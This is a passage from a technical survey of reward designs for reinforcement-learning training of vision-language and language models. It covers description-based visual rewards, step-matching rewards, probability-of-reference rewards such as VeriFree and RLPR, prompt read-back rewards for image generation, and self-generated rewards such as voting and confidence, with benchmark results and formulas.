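The published Perception-R1 model scored 45.2% on these benchmarks, 7 points below Vision-SR1. This gap is weak evidence about the two rewards, because Perception-R1 was trained on 1,442 geometry problems and Vision-SR1 on a much larger and more varied set. The order reversed when Miao and colleagues tested both models on eight benchmarks of their choice, with Perception-R1 scoring 45.5% and Vision-SR1 44.9%. A model that they had trained with ordinary GRPO on other data also scored 45.5%. The gains from each reward in its own experiment are more informative. On 7-billion-parameter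 Qwen models, the judge added 1.4 points and the second pass added 1.5. The checker seems to do about as well as the judge, although both gains are small and the benchmarks differ.

It is less clear whether the second pass makes a model look more carefully. Li and colleagues measured the "language shortcut rate", which is how often a model answered correctly but gave a description from which Gemini 2.5 Flash could not derive the answer. They report that the visual reward lowered this rate from 10.1% to 9.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the paper's figures for the seven benchmarks average 8.7% both with and without the reward. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the figures average 8.4% with the reward and 9.1% without it.

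Additional tests were more favorable to the visual reward. On OmniSpatial, a test of spatial reasoning, the larger Qwen model scored 44.2% with the reward and 31.1% without it. MiMo-VL gained only 2.3 points. On a test built to catch answers based on text alone, both models gained a little over 1 point.

### Who answers from the description

The visual reward depends on the model that reads the description as well as on the description itself. Later and parallel methods differ mainly in which model does this:

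| Method | Answers from the description | Reward for the description | Further models in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-SR1 | The policy, once | 1 or 0 | None |
| CapRL | A separate 3-billion-parameter text model, on several questions | Share of right answers | The text model |
| Blindfolded reasoner | A separate 14-billion-parameter text model, once | 1 or 0 | The text model, which also grades the answers |
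| PRCO | The policy in a second role, eight times | Share of right answers, or 0 if the description gives the answer away | A model that looks for such giveaways |

Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, wanted to train a model to write good captions in general. A caption has no single correct wording to store as a reference, and when the team tried judge models as graders, the policy learned to write captions that were too long or too short. Their solution was to store multiple-choice questions about each image. The policy writes its caption without seeing them. A small text model then answers $N$ of the questions from the caption, with the options in random order, and the reward is the share it gets right:

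$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat a_k = a_k^*]$$

The text model is a second model to run, but it doesn't judge the caption. Each answer counts as right only if it exactly matches the reference answer.

The trained 3-billion-parameter model beat its starting point by an average of 8.4% in Prism, a framework for testing how informative captions are, and came close to a 72-billion-parameter model. Xing and colleagues also used its captions to train other vision models. One model trained on a million of these captions scored 6.8% higher on questions about infographics and 3.6% higher on questions about charts than when it was trained on a million captions from an existing dataset. This is useful evidence because the task differs from the one that supplied the reward.

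In *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a policy that alternates between passages that record what it sees and passages that reason about it. A text model, which they call a "blindfolded reasoner", receives only the question and the recorded observations. If the policy's final answer is wrong but the reasoner's is right, the observations were good enough, so training reduces the penalty on those tokens. If both are wrong, training increases that penalty.

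In the team's ablations, dropping the perception reward lowered the average on three benchmarks of fine visual detail from 82.6% to 77.4%. Adding the perception reward to the answer reward gave 80.0%, so about half of the benefit came from how the method assigned blame. Accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks hardly changed. This suggests that the average gains of Vision-SR1 and Perception-R1 may be small partly because the averages include benchmarks where seeing isn't the main difficulty.

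The method isn't fully judge-free, because the 14-billion-parameter model also grades free-form answers by following a written procedure step by step. On 273 deliberately difficult pairs of answer and reference, this procedure was right 91.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% for a simple prompt and 67.0% for fixed rules.

PRCO, the method of Miao and colleagues, gives one policy two roles. An "Observer" writes four captions for a question, and a "Solver" attempts the question eight times from each caption. A caption earns a reward of 0.75 if six of its eight attempts are correct. Training compares captions only with other captions and answers only with other answers, so each role's advantage applies to its own tokens. Vision-SR1's formula does not ensure this for descriptions. The Solver sees the image only after the first 40 of 200 training steps.

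On the eight benchmarks, PRCO raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average from 42.5% to 49.6%, compared with 45.5% for GRPO and 47.4% for DAPO. Perception errors fell by 39.2%, compared with 7.6% for GRPO. Updating the policy only on the Solver's answers gave an average of 48.2%, so training the captions contributed 1.4 points of the improvement. Scoring captions with a fixed copy of the original model instead of the Solver also gave 48.2%. Miao and colleagues conclude that the Observer learns more from a Solver that changes along with it. That may be right, but the fixed model also becomes weaker relative to the Solver as the Solver improves, and they did not test a stronger fixed model.

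### Where the second answer misleads

In the sales chart example, the visual reward separated good descriptions from bad ones, but a few changes to the description or the question make it fail.

The description can state the answer. If it ends with "the difference is 25", the second pass only has to copy the number. Copying earns the visual reward only when the number is right, but the visual reward then duplicates the answer reward and no longer tests the description. The language shortcut rate would not reveal the problem, because Gemini could copy the number too.

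PRCO guards against this with an 8-billion-parameter model that reads each caption and sets the reward to zero if the caption contains the answer. Without this guard, average accuracy fell from 49.6% to 48.7%. Most of the drop came from a single benchmark, and two of the eight scores rose, so this is weak evidence that such leaks do much harm. The guard is also a judge that makes errors, and some questions force it to either reject an accurate caption or allow a leak. If the question asks for the height of the fourth bar, an accurate description has to include the answer. CapRL avoids the problem because its policy writes the caption without being given the questions.

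Another failure occurs when the answer doesn't depend on the picture. If the question is which quarter includes December, every description passes, even an empty one. This may do no damage in GRPO, since a group with equal rewards has no effect. Multiple-choice questions are worse, because with four options a worthless description passes a quarter of the time by random guessing. CapRL reduces this risk by using several questions per caption and keeping only those that a vision model answers correctly with the image and incorrectly without it.

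Such questions are common in training data. One example is ViRL39K, which PRCO uses for training and which supplies part of the data for the blindfolded reasoner. When Ye and colleagues removed the images from its free-form questions, Google's Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy and InternVL3-9B kept about half.

They also showed that well-chosen questions can make a separate reward for descriptions unnecessary. They generated plots of labeled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. The question doesn't name the point, so the model has to find it in the image. They paired each plot with another that had the same question but usually a different answer. They used the ordinary reward for a correct answer in the right format. On plots with more points than any in training, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 42.5% to 74.0% in 30 steps and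 to 87.5% in 100. With gray training images, it gained almost nothing in 30 steps with any of the four random seeds.

In a further test, Ye and colleagues kept the images but added to each training prompt a caption containing the information needed to answer. The model earned just as much reward, but when later tested on the image alone, it gained 12.0 points instead of 32.3. So a model can learn to use the image from final-answer rewards if that is the only way to earn them. The skill carried over to other tasks with plotted points, but much less to tables and other formats. The study did not test the approach on photographs.

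Training only on these plots also lowered the model's score on ordinary questions, from 50.9% to 41.9% on held-out ViRL39K. When plots made up one third of the training mixture, the model kept most of the visual gain and scored 51.9%, still below the 54.8% it reached when trained on ordinary questions alone.

Third, a good description can lose its reward because of weak reasoning. The second pass might have all four sales figures and still subtract wrongly. To measure this for the blindfolded reasoner, Wang and colleagues had three people judge whether each of 979 descriptions was sufficient to reach the answer. The reasoner's results matched the majority judgment in 86.3% of cases. It failed on 90 of the 640 descriptions that people considered sufficient, a false-negative rate of 14%, and succeeded on 44 of the other 339, a false-positive rate of 13%. That gives a $J$ of about 0.73, well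 above the 0.50 of the model verifier on MATH-500 but below the 0.90 of the rule checker.

Wang and colleagues argue that their way of assigning blame makes training robust to the reasoner's false negatives. But as they define it, the protection applies only when the reasoner succeeds. If the reasoner wrongly fails on a good description and the policy's final answer is also wrong, the description gets the increased penalty. A policy that reads its own descriptions probably makes more of these errors when it is small, because it has to do the reasoning that the 14-billion-parameter model does here. PRCO's eight attempts average out random slips, but they don't help if the Solver cannot solve the problem at all.

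When the Solver can see the image, the opposite error occurs, because it can succeed despite a poor caption. PRCO therefore withholds the image at first. Without that phase, caption rewards quickly became more similar during training, and average accuracy fell to 47.2%. Withholding the image throughout gave an average accuracy of 47.7%, since some geometric details are hard to put into words.

Finally, the second answer tests only the parts of the description that the question needs. A description that gives second-quarter sales as 50 instead of 55 and includes a nonexistent fifth bar of height 45 still leads to the answer 25, so it receives the full reward. Perception-R1 has a similar gap because its reward counts how many listed facts appear in the response and does not penalize false statements about other things. Asking several questions per image, as CapRL does, covers more of the image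 but cannot cover all of it.

The evidence on this failure is indirect. The human raters in the blindfolded-reasoner study judged whether a description was sufficient, and a description can be sufficient even if it includes false extra details. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to rate 800 captions for accuracy and completeness, four for each of 200 questions. When two captions for the same question were compared, GPT-5.5's rating and PRCO's reward were higher for the same caption 73.5% of the time. The reward is therefore informative about quality, but relying on it would be risky where every statement in a description matters, as in a medical report.

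### Checking the steps against stored results

A checker can also grade the reasoning itself if each training question comes with more than one stored result. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, used solutions from an existing dataset whose steps already carried labels of correct or incorrect, and kept the correct steps. For the sales chart, the stored results might be 60, 35 and 25. The policy has to write numbered steps, each ending in a boxed result. Fixed rules then compare these results with the stored ones in order, and each stored result can match only once. If the response has $M$ steps and $z_i$ is 1 when step $i$ matches and 0 otherwise, the step reward and the total are

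$$R_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i$$

$$R = 0.10\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{right}} + 0.75\,R_{\text{right}}\,R_{\text{step}}\,(1 + 0.15\,R_{\text{cons}})$$

$R_{\text{right}}$ is 1 if the final answer is correct, and $R_{\text{cons}}$ is 1 if the last step agrees with the final answer. Because $R_{\text{right}}$ multiplies the step reward, a wrong answer earns at most 0.10, however good its steps are. This stops the policy from collecting credit for partial matches. But a group of eight well-formed wrong answers has no effect on training, just as with an ordinary checker, so the method doesn't help with questions the policy never solves. A judge that gives partial credit can help there, but only if that credit is accurate.

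The step reward makes a difference when several answers are right. A response with the results 60, 35 and 25 earns 1.21. Another valid solution would compute the change from each quarter to the next, which gives 15, −20 and 25, and observe that the last change runs from the worst quarter to the best. Only the 25 matches a stored result, so this solution earns 0.64. If the other seven responses in its group follow the stored steps, the alternative gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as a correct answer that a checker rejects for its notation. The team acknowledges that valid derivations that differ from the stored one can lose credit.

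The formula also doesn't penalize missing steps, because it divides by the number of steps the policy wrote. A response with a single step that contains only 25 still earns 1.21, even though it doesn't show which values the policy read from the chart. Rules of this kind only work for steps that end in a number, an expression or a short phrase. Other steps still need a judge, as in rubrics that divide their criteria between a program and a judge.

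The reported gains do not show how much the step reward contributed. Training raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 50.8% to 54.4% for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 60.3% to 64.4% for a 4-billion-parameter one, and from 66.2% to 70.6% for an 8-billion-parameter one. But the training also included 5,000 worked solutions to imitate and exercises in judging answers and finding errors. Removing parts of those exercises lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 points. The team did not train a comparison model with the same additions and a reward for the final answer alone.

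## Rewarding the probability of a reference answer instead of judging the answer

Storing more answers and steps does not help when fixed rules cannot match them. VeriFree, RLPR and similar methods avoid comparing texts by basing the reward on the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer after reasoning.

Suppose the question is how much juice each person gets when five people share eight liters equally, and the reference answer is "8/5". The policy writes its reasoning. The software cuts the response off where the final answer would begin, adds "8/5" and runs the policy once over the whole text. This pass computes the probability the policy assigns to each token of "8/5", without generating new text. The probability should be high if the reasoning ended by dividing eight by five, and low if it divided five by eight.

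### The same objective with less noise

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, derive VeriFree, the basic version of this reward, from the ordinary checker's reward. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the policy's reasoning, $y$ its answer and $y^*$ the reference answer. If only one wording is correct, a checker gives 1 when $y = y^*$ and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is

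$$J = \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\,\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

Only the reference answer's term in the sum is nonzero, so training with the reward $R(z) = \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$ has the same objective as training with an exact-match checker.

VeriFree's reward is less noisy than the reward from a checker that grades one sampled answer. If the policy gives "8/5" a probability of 0.7 after some piece of reasoning, the checker returns 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the other 30%, while VeriFree returns 0.7 every time. Both rewards average 0.7, but the checker's has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 that comes only from sampling the answer.

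The gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[R(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z\mid x) + R(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\Big]$$

The first part reinforces reasoning that makes the reference answer likely. The second trains the policy to write the reference answer after that reasoning, as in supervised fine-tuning, but weighted by $R(z)$. Zhou and colleagues subtract a baseline, the average reward of the question's other rollouts, from the reward in the first part only. Leaving out this baseline lowered final accuracy by more than 3 points in a test on a small model.

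The weight on the second part matters when the reasoning is wrong. Suppose the reasoning concludes that 7 apples are left, but the reference answer is 6. Two earlier methods, JEPO and LaTRO, give the second part a weight of 1, so they train the policy to write "6" after an argument for 7. VeriFree gives this update almost no weight because "6" is improbable after that argument.

The lower variance carries over to the gradient. Let $\hat G_{\text{check}}$ be the gradient estimate from one sampled piece of reasoning and one sampled answer, and $\hat G_{\text{VF}}$ the VeriFree estimate from the same reasoning. Averaging $\hat G_{\text{check}}$ over all possible answers gives exactly $\hat G_{\text{VF}}$, so by the law of total variance

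$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat G_{\text{check}}) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat G_{\text{VF}}) + \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat G_{\text{check}}\mid z)\big]$$

The last term cannot be negative, so VeriFree's gradient never varies more than the checker's. The proof assumes a checker that accepts a single string. A checker that also accepts the equivalent answer "1.6" has a different objective, so the theorem does not apply to it.

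### VeriFree against a model verifier

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, with reference answers shorter than seven tokens. For comparison, they trained the same models with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier fine-tuned to decide whether an answer matches the reference. The table shows accuracy on the knowledge tests MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond.

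| Model and test | Before training | Model verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, MMLU-Pro | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| 4B, MMLU-Pro | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| 8B, MMLU-Pro | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 1.7B, GPQA-Diamond | 17.7% | 36.4% | 30.3% |
| 4B, GPQA-Diamond | 24.7% | 44.4% | 42.4% |
| 8B, GPQA-Diamond | 38.9% | 43.9% | 44.4% |

On SuperGPQA, a larger test of graduate-level questions, VeriFree beat the verifier runs by 0.3 to 0.9 points at every model size. GPQA-Diamond is small, and when the team averaged four attempts per question, VeriFree was 0.5 points behind for the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.4 ahead for the largest. The two rewards did about equally well on these tests, and the main exception was the smallest model's GPQA-Diamond score. The verifier runs also penalized bad formatting and answers much longer or shorter than the reference, so the runs differed in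 more than the source of the correctness signal.

All three tests are multiple-choice. The team also used six mathematics tests, most of which require a written answer. VeriFree beat the verifier on four of them with the 8-billion-parameter model but on only one with the smallest model. The 4-billion-parameter model, trained on mathematics alone, scored 84.6% on MATH-500 with VeriFree and 83.8% with a rule checker. The derivation predicts a close result for short mathematical answers, which usually have few acceptable wordings.

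### Averaging over the answer's tokens

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one improbable token can nearly erase the reward. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, use the mean instead. The table shows both for a three-token reference answer after three different pieces of reasoning:

| Token probabilities | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.63 |
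| 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 | 0.0081 | 0.60 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.50 |

From the first row to the second, the product falls by a factor of ten but the mean falls by only 0.03. If the third token is improbable because the policy prefers a synonym, the small drop in the mean is appropriate. But if that token is the digit that decides the answer, 0.63 is too high a reward for reasoning after which the policy would write something else nine times out of ten. The two rewards can also rank reasoning differently, since the product is highest in the third row and the mean is highest in the first.

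Some tokens are easy to guess from the question alone, such as a unit of measurement. RLPR therefore computes a second score $r'$, the mean probability of the same tokens when the policy answers without reasoning, and subtracts it from the first score $r$:

$$\hat r = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; r - r')\big)$$

If the three tokens had probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.05 without reasoning, $r'$ would be 0.55, and the first row's reward would shrink from 0.63 to 0.08. But $r'$ is the same for every rollout of a question, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Only the limit at zero has an effect, because it gives the same reward to all reasoning that makes the reference less likely than it would be without reasoning. In the team's ablation, dropping this step still lowered accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, from 55.4% to 52.7%.

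DAPO discards questions whose rewards are all the same, but rewards based on probabilities are almost never exactly equal. RLPR instead discards questions whose rewards have a low standard deviation, using a threshold that follows a running average of recent standard deviations. Without this filter, TheoremQA accuracy was 2.9 points lower.

The choice between mean and product made by far the largest difference. With the product, the trained model scored 33.5% on TheoremQA, below the 41.4% it scored before training.

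Yu and colleagues measured how well the reward separates right responses from wrong ones by having people label eight responses to each of 100 questions, half from mathematics and half from other fields. They then computed the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a right response scores higher than a wrong one, with ties counted as half. On the general questions, a rule checker reached 0.61 and the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier 0.69, while Gupta and Joshi put RLPR's figure at about 0.90. On mathematics, the rule checker reached 0.95 and the verifier 0.92, which left little room for the probability reward to do better.

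For a grader that returns only 0 or 1, the AUC equals $(1+J)/2$. The AUCs on general questions therefore correspond to a $J$ of about 0.22 for the rule checker and 0.38 for the verifier. On mathematics, the rule checker's AUC of 0.95 corresponds to a $J$ of 0.90, the same as on MATH-500. The labeled sample is small. The responses came from a separate released model, so the test doesn't show whether the reward stays this accurate while a policy trains on it.

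The advantage was smaller in training than in AUC. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, RLPR averaged 53.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for a rule checker on the same questions and 52.0% for a published model trained with the verifier. The gain over the rule checker was larger for Llama-3.1-8B (42.3% against 38.5%). Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with VeriFree's published code and got 49.4%. The VeriFree paper used newer Qwen3 models, so this rerun may understate the method's performance.

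The two methods also train the policy on different text. VeriFree trains on the reference answer, whereas RLPR reinforces the policy's whole response, including the answer it wrote. If good reasoning ends in a miscopied number, RLPR can reward the wrong number along with the reasoning.

### What happens with long answers

If the policy gives every token a probability of 0.9, a six-token answer has a probability of 0.53 and a 200-token answer about 0.0000000007. The natural logarithm of the second number is about −21, which is easier to work with, so Yang and colleagues consider log-probabilities more practical for long references. They also describe NOVER, which ranks the rollouts in a group by how predictable each makes the reference, so the size of the numbers no longer matters. *GeneralThinker* (2026) adds a log-probability reward because, when every rollout fails, the log-probabilities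 still differ and can show which reasoning came closest.

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared these rewards under the same conditions. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on MATH, which has short answers, and on a set of written proofs. Nothing could check the proofs automatically, so the team measured the perplexity of the reference proof (lower is better). These are the results for a Llama model:

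| Training | MATH, most likely answer | MATH, sampled answer | Perplexity of reference proof | Reasoning before proof, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 3.62 | 474 |
| Exact match, 1 or 0 | 42.7% | 41.4% | – | – |
| Probability, as in VeriFree | 44.2% | 41.4% | 3.62 | 470 |
| Mean token probability, as in RLPR | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 3.04 | 9 |
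| Supervised fine-tuning without reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 3.04 | 5 |

On MATH, all the rewards worked about equally well when the model always chose its most likely next token. With random sampling, the log-probability reward did worse. This reward increases as much when the reference answer's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.1 as when it rises from 0.1 to 1, so the model learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer and sometimes samples a wrong one.

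On proofs, the model learned nothing from the plain probability reward. Models trained with the other two rewards matched supervised fine-tuning, but their reasoning shrank to about nine tokens, including formatting. They had learned to predict the proof directly, which can be learned through supervised fine-tuning without sampling rollouts.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues present the log-probability as the one reward that works in every setting. For long answers, their results support only the weaker claim that it does no worse than fine-tuning. Perplexity also doesn't show whether the model's own proofs are valid.

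They found a possible cause in the untrained models, where shorter reasoning was associated with a higher log-probability for the reference. Training would then favor short reasoning before the model had learned to use longer reasoning well. Penalties that kept the reasoning long made the results worse. Much longer training might help, since JEPO eventually beat fine-tuning in an earlier study that trained about ten times as long.

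Answer length does not fully explain this either. When Zhou and colleagues trained with JEPO, which uses log-probabilities, on their short-answer questions, the reasoning also nearly disappeared. They blame noisy data and the fixed weight that JEPO gives to the reference answer.

The evidence on the plain product for longer answers is mixed. The plain product failed on the proofs and in RLPR's ablation, but when Zhou and colleagues trained a model with VeriFree on a set that included longer references, it scored 63.2% on MMLU-Pro, against 63.5% with short references only. Long answers have rewards near zero, so they may have added little to the update, and the model may have learned mostly from the short answers in the mixture.

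### Reading the prompt back from a picture

For a model that generates pictures, the prompt can serve as the reference. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Read It Back*, call their version SpectraReward. The policy generates a picture $y$ from a prompt $x$ with $T$ tokens. A pretrained vision-language model $M$, which stays fixed, then takes the picture as input and computes how probable the prompt is:

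$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log p_M(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t},\,y)$$

The prompts already in the training set serve as the reference answers, so nobody has to write any. The reward needs a second model, but that model doesn't generate a verdict. In a variant called Self-SpectraReward, a policy that can read pictures as well as generate them scores its own pictures.

An error in a picture mainly lowers the probability of the words it concerns. When a prompt asked for two cats and the picture showed five, most of the drop was at the word "Two". Common words are easy to predict without the picture, so they add about the same amount to the score of every picture for a prompt. As with RLPR's $r'$, this amount cancels within the group.

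Huang and colleagues trained BAGEL, a model that reads and generates pictures, and tested it on GenEval, which checks whether generated pictures match their prompts. The score rose from 84.0 to 88.3 with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as the scorer, and to 89.5 when BAGEL scored itself. They also tried two more familiar ways of getting a reward from a vision-language model:

| Reward | GenEval score after training |
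|---|---|
| No training | 84.0 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 77.7 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the picture shows the prompt | 83.1 |
| Log-probability of the prompt | 89.5 |

Training on the judge's ratings left the policy worse than no training. This may be partly because a five-point scale produces many ties among 16 pictures generated from the same prompt. The result is direct evidence that a model's probabilities can contain useful information even when the model is a poor judge, though it comes from one policy and the prompts for the two judges were simple.

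A larger scorer did not always help. Using Qwen models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters as scorers led to scores of 87.8, 88.3 and 86.8. The team suspects that describing pictures is a basic skill that stops improving once a model reaches moderate size, and that BAGEL does well as its own scorer because it reads pictures in a way that suits the ones it generates. The team did not test either explanation directly, and the differences are small.

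The reward covers only what the prompt mentions, so a picture can score well and still be ugly. In principle, a policy could also get a high score by writing the prompt's words into the picture. With long prompts, one wrong detail barely changes the average over many tokens. Huang and colleagues tried normalizing each token's score before averaging. This raised the result on one set of long prompts from 84.3 to 85.1 but lowered GenEval from 89.5 to 88.4, so they kept the plain average.

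Using a model to score how well an image and text match, without asking it for a verdict, is an older idea. CogView, a 2021 image generator, ranked its outputs by the likelihood of their captions. *Efficient Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used image-text similarity instead of a judge when training a model to describe pictures.

The model wrote two descriptions of each of 100,000 pictures. As it wrote, the software mixed its normal token probabilities with those it produced without seeing the picture. The description with less mixing was initially labeled the better one. CLIP then scored how well each sentence matched the picture, and the software swapped the labels if the description labeled worse had the higher average score. The software also used the gap between the two scores to select pairs for training. The model learned from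 these pairs by direct preference optimization, which makes the better description more likely relative to the worse one without computing rewards during training.

The trained model described pictures more accurately than the original on two tests. CLIP's mistakes can mislabel a pair, but the pairs are fixed before training starts, so the model cannot adapt its answers to CLIP's weaknesses during training.

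### Paraphrases, missing references and test graders

One of VeriFree's training questions asks what type of object astronomers use with the period-luminosity relation. The reference is "cepheid variable stars", and the policy answered "Cepheid variables". Exact match would give this answer no reward. A probability reward gives it some, but the policy's capital letter and shorter ending both lower the probability of the reference wording. Gupta and Joshi conclude that probability rewards still give correct paraphrases too little credit, and that VeriFree in effect replaces the false positives of a model verifier with the false negatives of exact match.

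This does less damage if every good rollout loses a similar share, since training compares rollouts of the same question. It does more damage when one line of reasoning leads naturally to "1.6" and another to "8/5", because the first then gets a lower reward than the second although both are right. Zhou and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding equivalent answers to a mathematics training set, and accuracy improved only slightly. Answers in law or medicine can be worded in more ways than mathematical answers, so the damage could be larger in those fields.

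A probability reward also needs a reference text. Many programming tasks come with tests but no reference solution, and for those Zhou and colleagues recommend running the tests. If the reference is wrong, the method still rewards whatever reasoning makes that reference likely. Rewards based on the policy's confidence in its own answer need no reference, but they include no check that the answer is correct.

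Comparing published results is difficult because the teams grade their final tests differently. Zhou and colleagues used the rule-based Math-Verify for mathematics. Yu and colleagues found that rules made mistakes on free-form answers and used language models as graders, including GPT-4.1 for the harder tests. Both teams tested the same three published models on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems:

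| Model | Score from Zhou and colleagues | Score from Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.9% | 49.4% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, 7B (trained with a rule checker) | 36.4% | 49.2% |
| General-Reasoner-7B (trained with a model verifier) | 23.5% | 51.7% |

General-Reasoner ranks last in one column and first in the other. The teams also sampled answers differently, so the graders may not explain the whole gap, but a method that looks worse under one grader could look better under another. On this test, VeriFree lowered the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's Math-Verify score from 38.2% to 30.5%. Without a second grader, it is hard to tell whether the model got worse at science or only changed how it writes its answers.

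## Rewards the model generates for itself, without a reference answer

Self-generated rewards allow training on questions that have no reference answer. The reward can depend on how often the policy's answers agree, how confident the policy was while generating them, how close together their internal representations are, or how the policy rates them when prompted as a judge. In short runs, some of these methods have performed nearly as well as training on reference answers.

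### Voting on the answer

For $N$ responses with final answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$, the majority answer $\hat a$ and the voting reward $r_i$ are

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a], \qquad r_i = \mathbb{1}[a_i = \hat a]$$

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the questions of each test without using the answers. They took a vote among 64 responses to each question and trained on 32 of them with GRPO. Accuracy before and after was as follows:

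| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

The models were trained on the same questions they were later tested on, so these scores are not comparable with those of models tested on unseen questions. However, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one test also raised its scores on the others.

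Voting works only when a program can compare the answers. He et al. list variants that relax this requirement or add a check. EMPO groups answers by meaning and rewards each answer according to its group's share of the samples. Co-Reward takes another vote on a reworded version of the question.

### Confidence and clusters of internal states

Certainty-based rewards need no final answer at all. Let $\pi_t(v)$ be the probability that the policy gives to token $v$ at step $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens, and let $V$ be the size of the vocabulary. Self-certainty and negative entropy are

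$$r_{\text{cert}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v}\log\frac{1/V}{\pi_t(v)}, \qquad r_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v}\pi_t(v)\log\pi_t(v)$$

Self-certainty and negative entropy both rise as the policy concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. With a four-token vocabulary, for example, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give a self-certainty of 0.12 and a negative entropy of −1.28, while probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08 and −0.17. Other methods reward the probability of the whole response or its average log-probability.

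*Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (Wen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to favor responses that would change the policy's parameters least if it trained on them, on the theory that such responses fit the current policy better. On Qwen2.5-7B, this improved average mathematics accuracy by 3.31% over INTUITOR, which rewards self-certainty.

Latent-GRPO, which Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Silence the Judge*, introduced, looks for agreement inside the network. For each response, the software takes the hidden state at the last token, a list of about a thousand numbers or more from which the model computes its next prediction. It scales these vectors to length 1, which gives $\tilde h_1,\dots,\tilde h_G$, and sets a center $\mu$ to their average direction. Then it repeats two steps a few times:

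$$w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \quad d_i = \lVert \tilde h_i-\mu\rVert, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i w_i\tilde h_i}{\lVert\sum_i w_i\tilde h_i\rVert}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the distances. Outliers get little weight, so the center moves toward the densest cluster. The reward is 1 for the response nearest the center and 0 for the farthest, with the others in between:

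$$R_i = \frac{d_{\max}-d_i}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}}$$

The idea rests on the observation that right answers cluster while wrong ones scatter. Among sampled responses to a school mathematics problem, the 913 right ones lay at an average distance of 0.249 from the center, and the 34 wrong ones at 1.029. But 96% of these responses were right, so any center of the group would be close to the right ones. This example doesn't show what happens when most responses share a mistake, which is the case that matters for a reward without a reference answer. The reward also always spreads a group's scores from 0 to 1, so a group of eight responses still produces an update when all of them are right or all are wrong.

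On GSM8K, Latent-GRPO beat a rule-based checker by 2.3 to 2.8 points at three model sizes. On MATH, it led by 36 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but something probably went wrong with the baseline, because the run with the checker ended at 42.1%, below the 55.6% that a model a third of the size reached with the checker. When Zhang and colleagues trained on a mixture of datasets and tested on five other benchmarks, the average score rose from 78.5% to 81.9% for the largest model and fell from 39.5% to 37.2% for the smallest.

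### The policy as its own judge

A policy can also grade its own responses in words. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, split each instruction into a checklist of $K$ yes-or-no requirements. The policy then judges its response to each requirement $J$ times. If $\hat p_k$ is the share of "yes" verdicts on requirement $k$ and $\tau$ is a threshold, the basic reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[\hat p_k\ge\tau]$$

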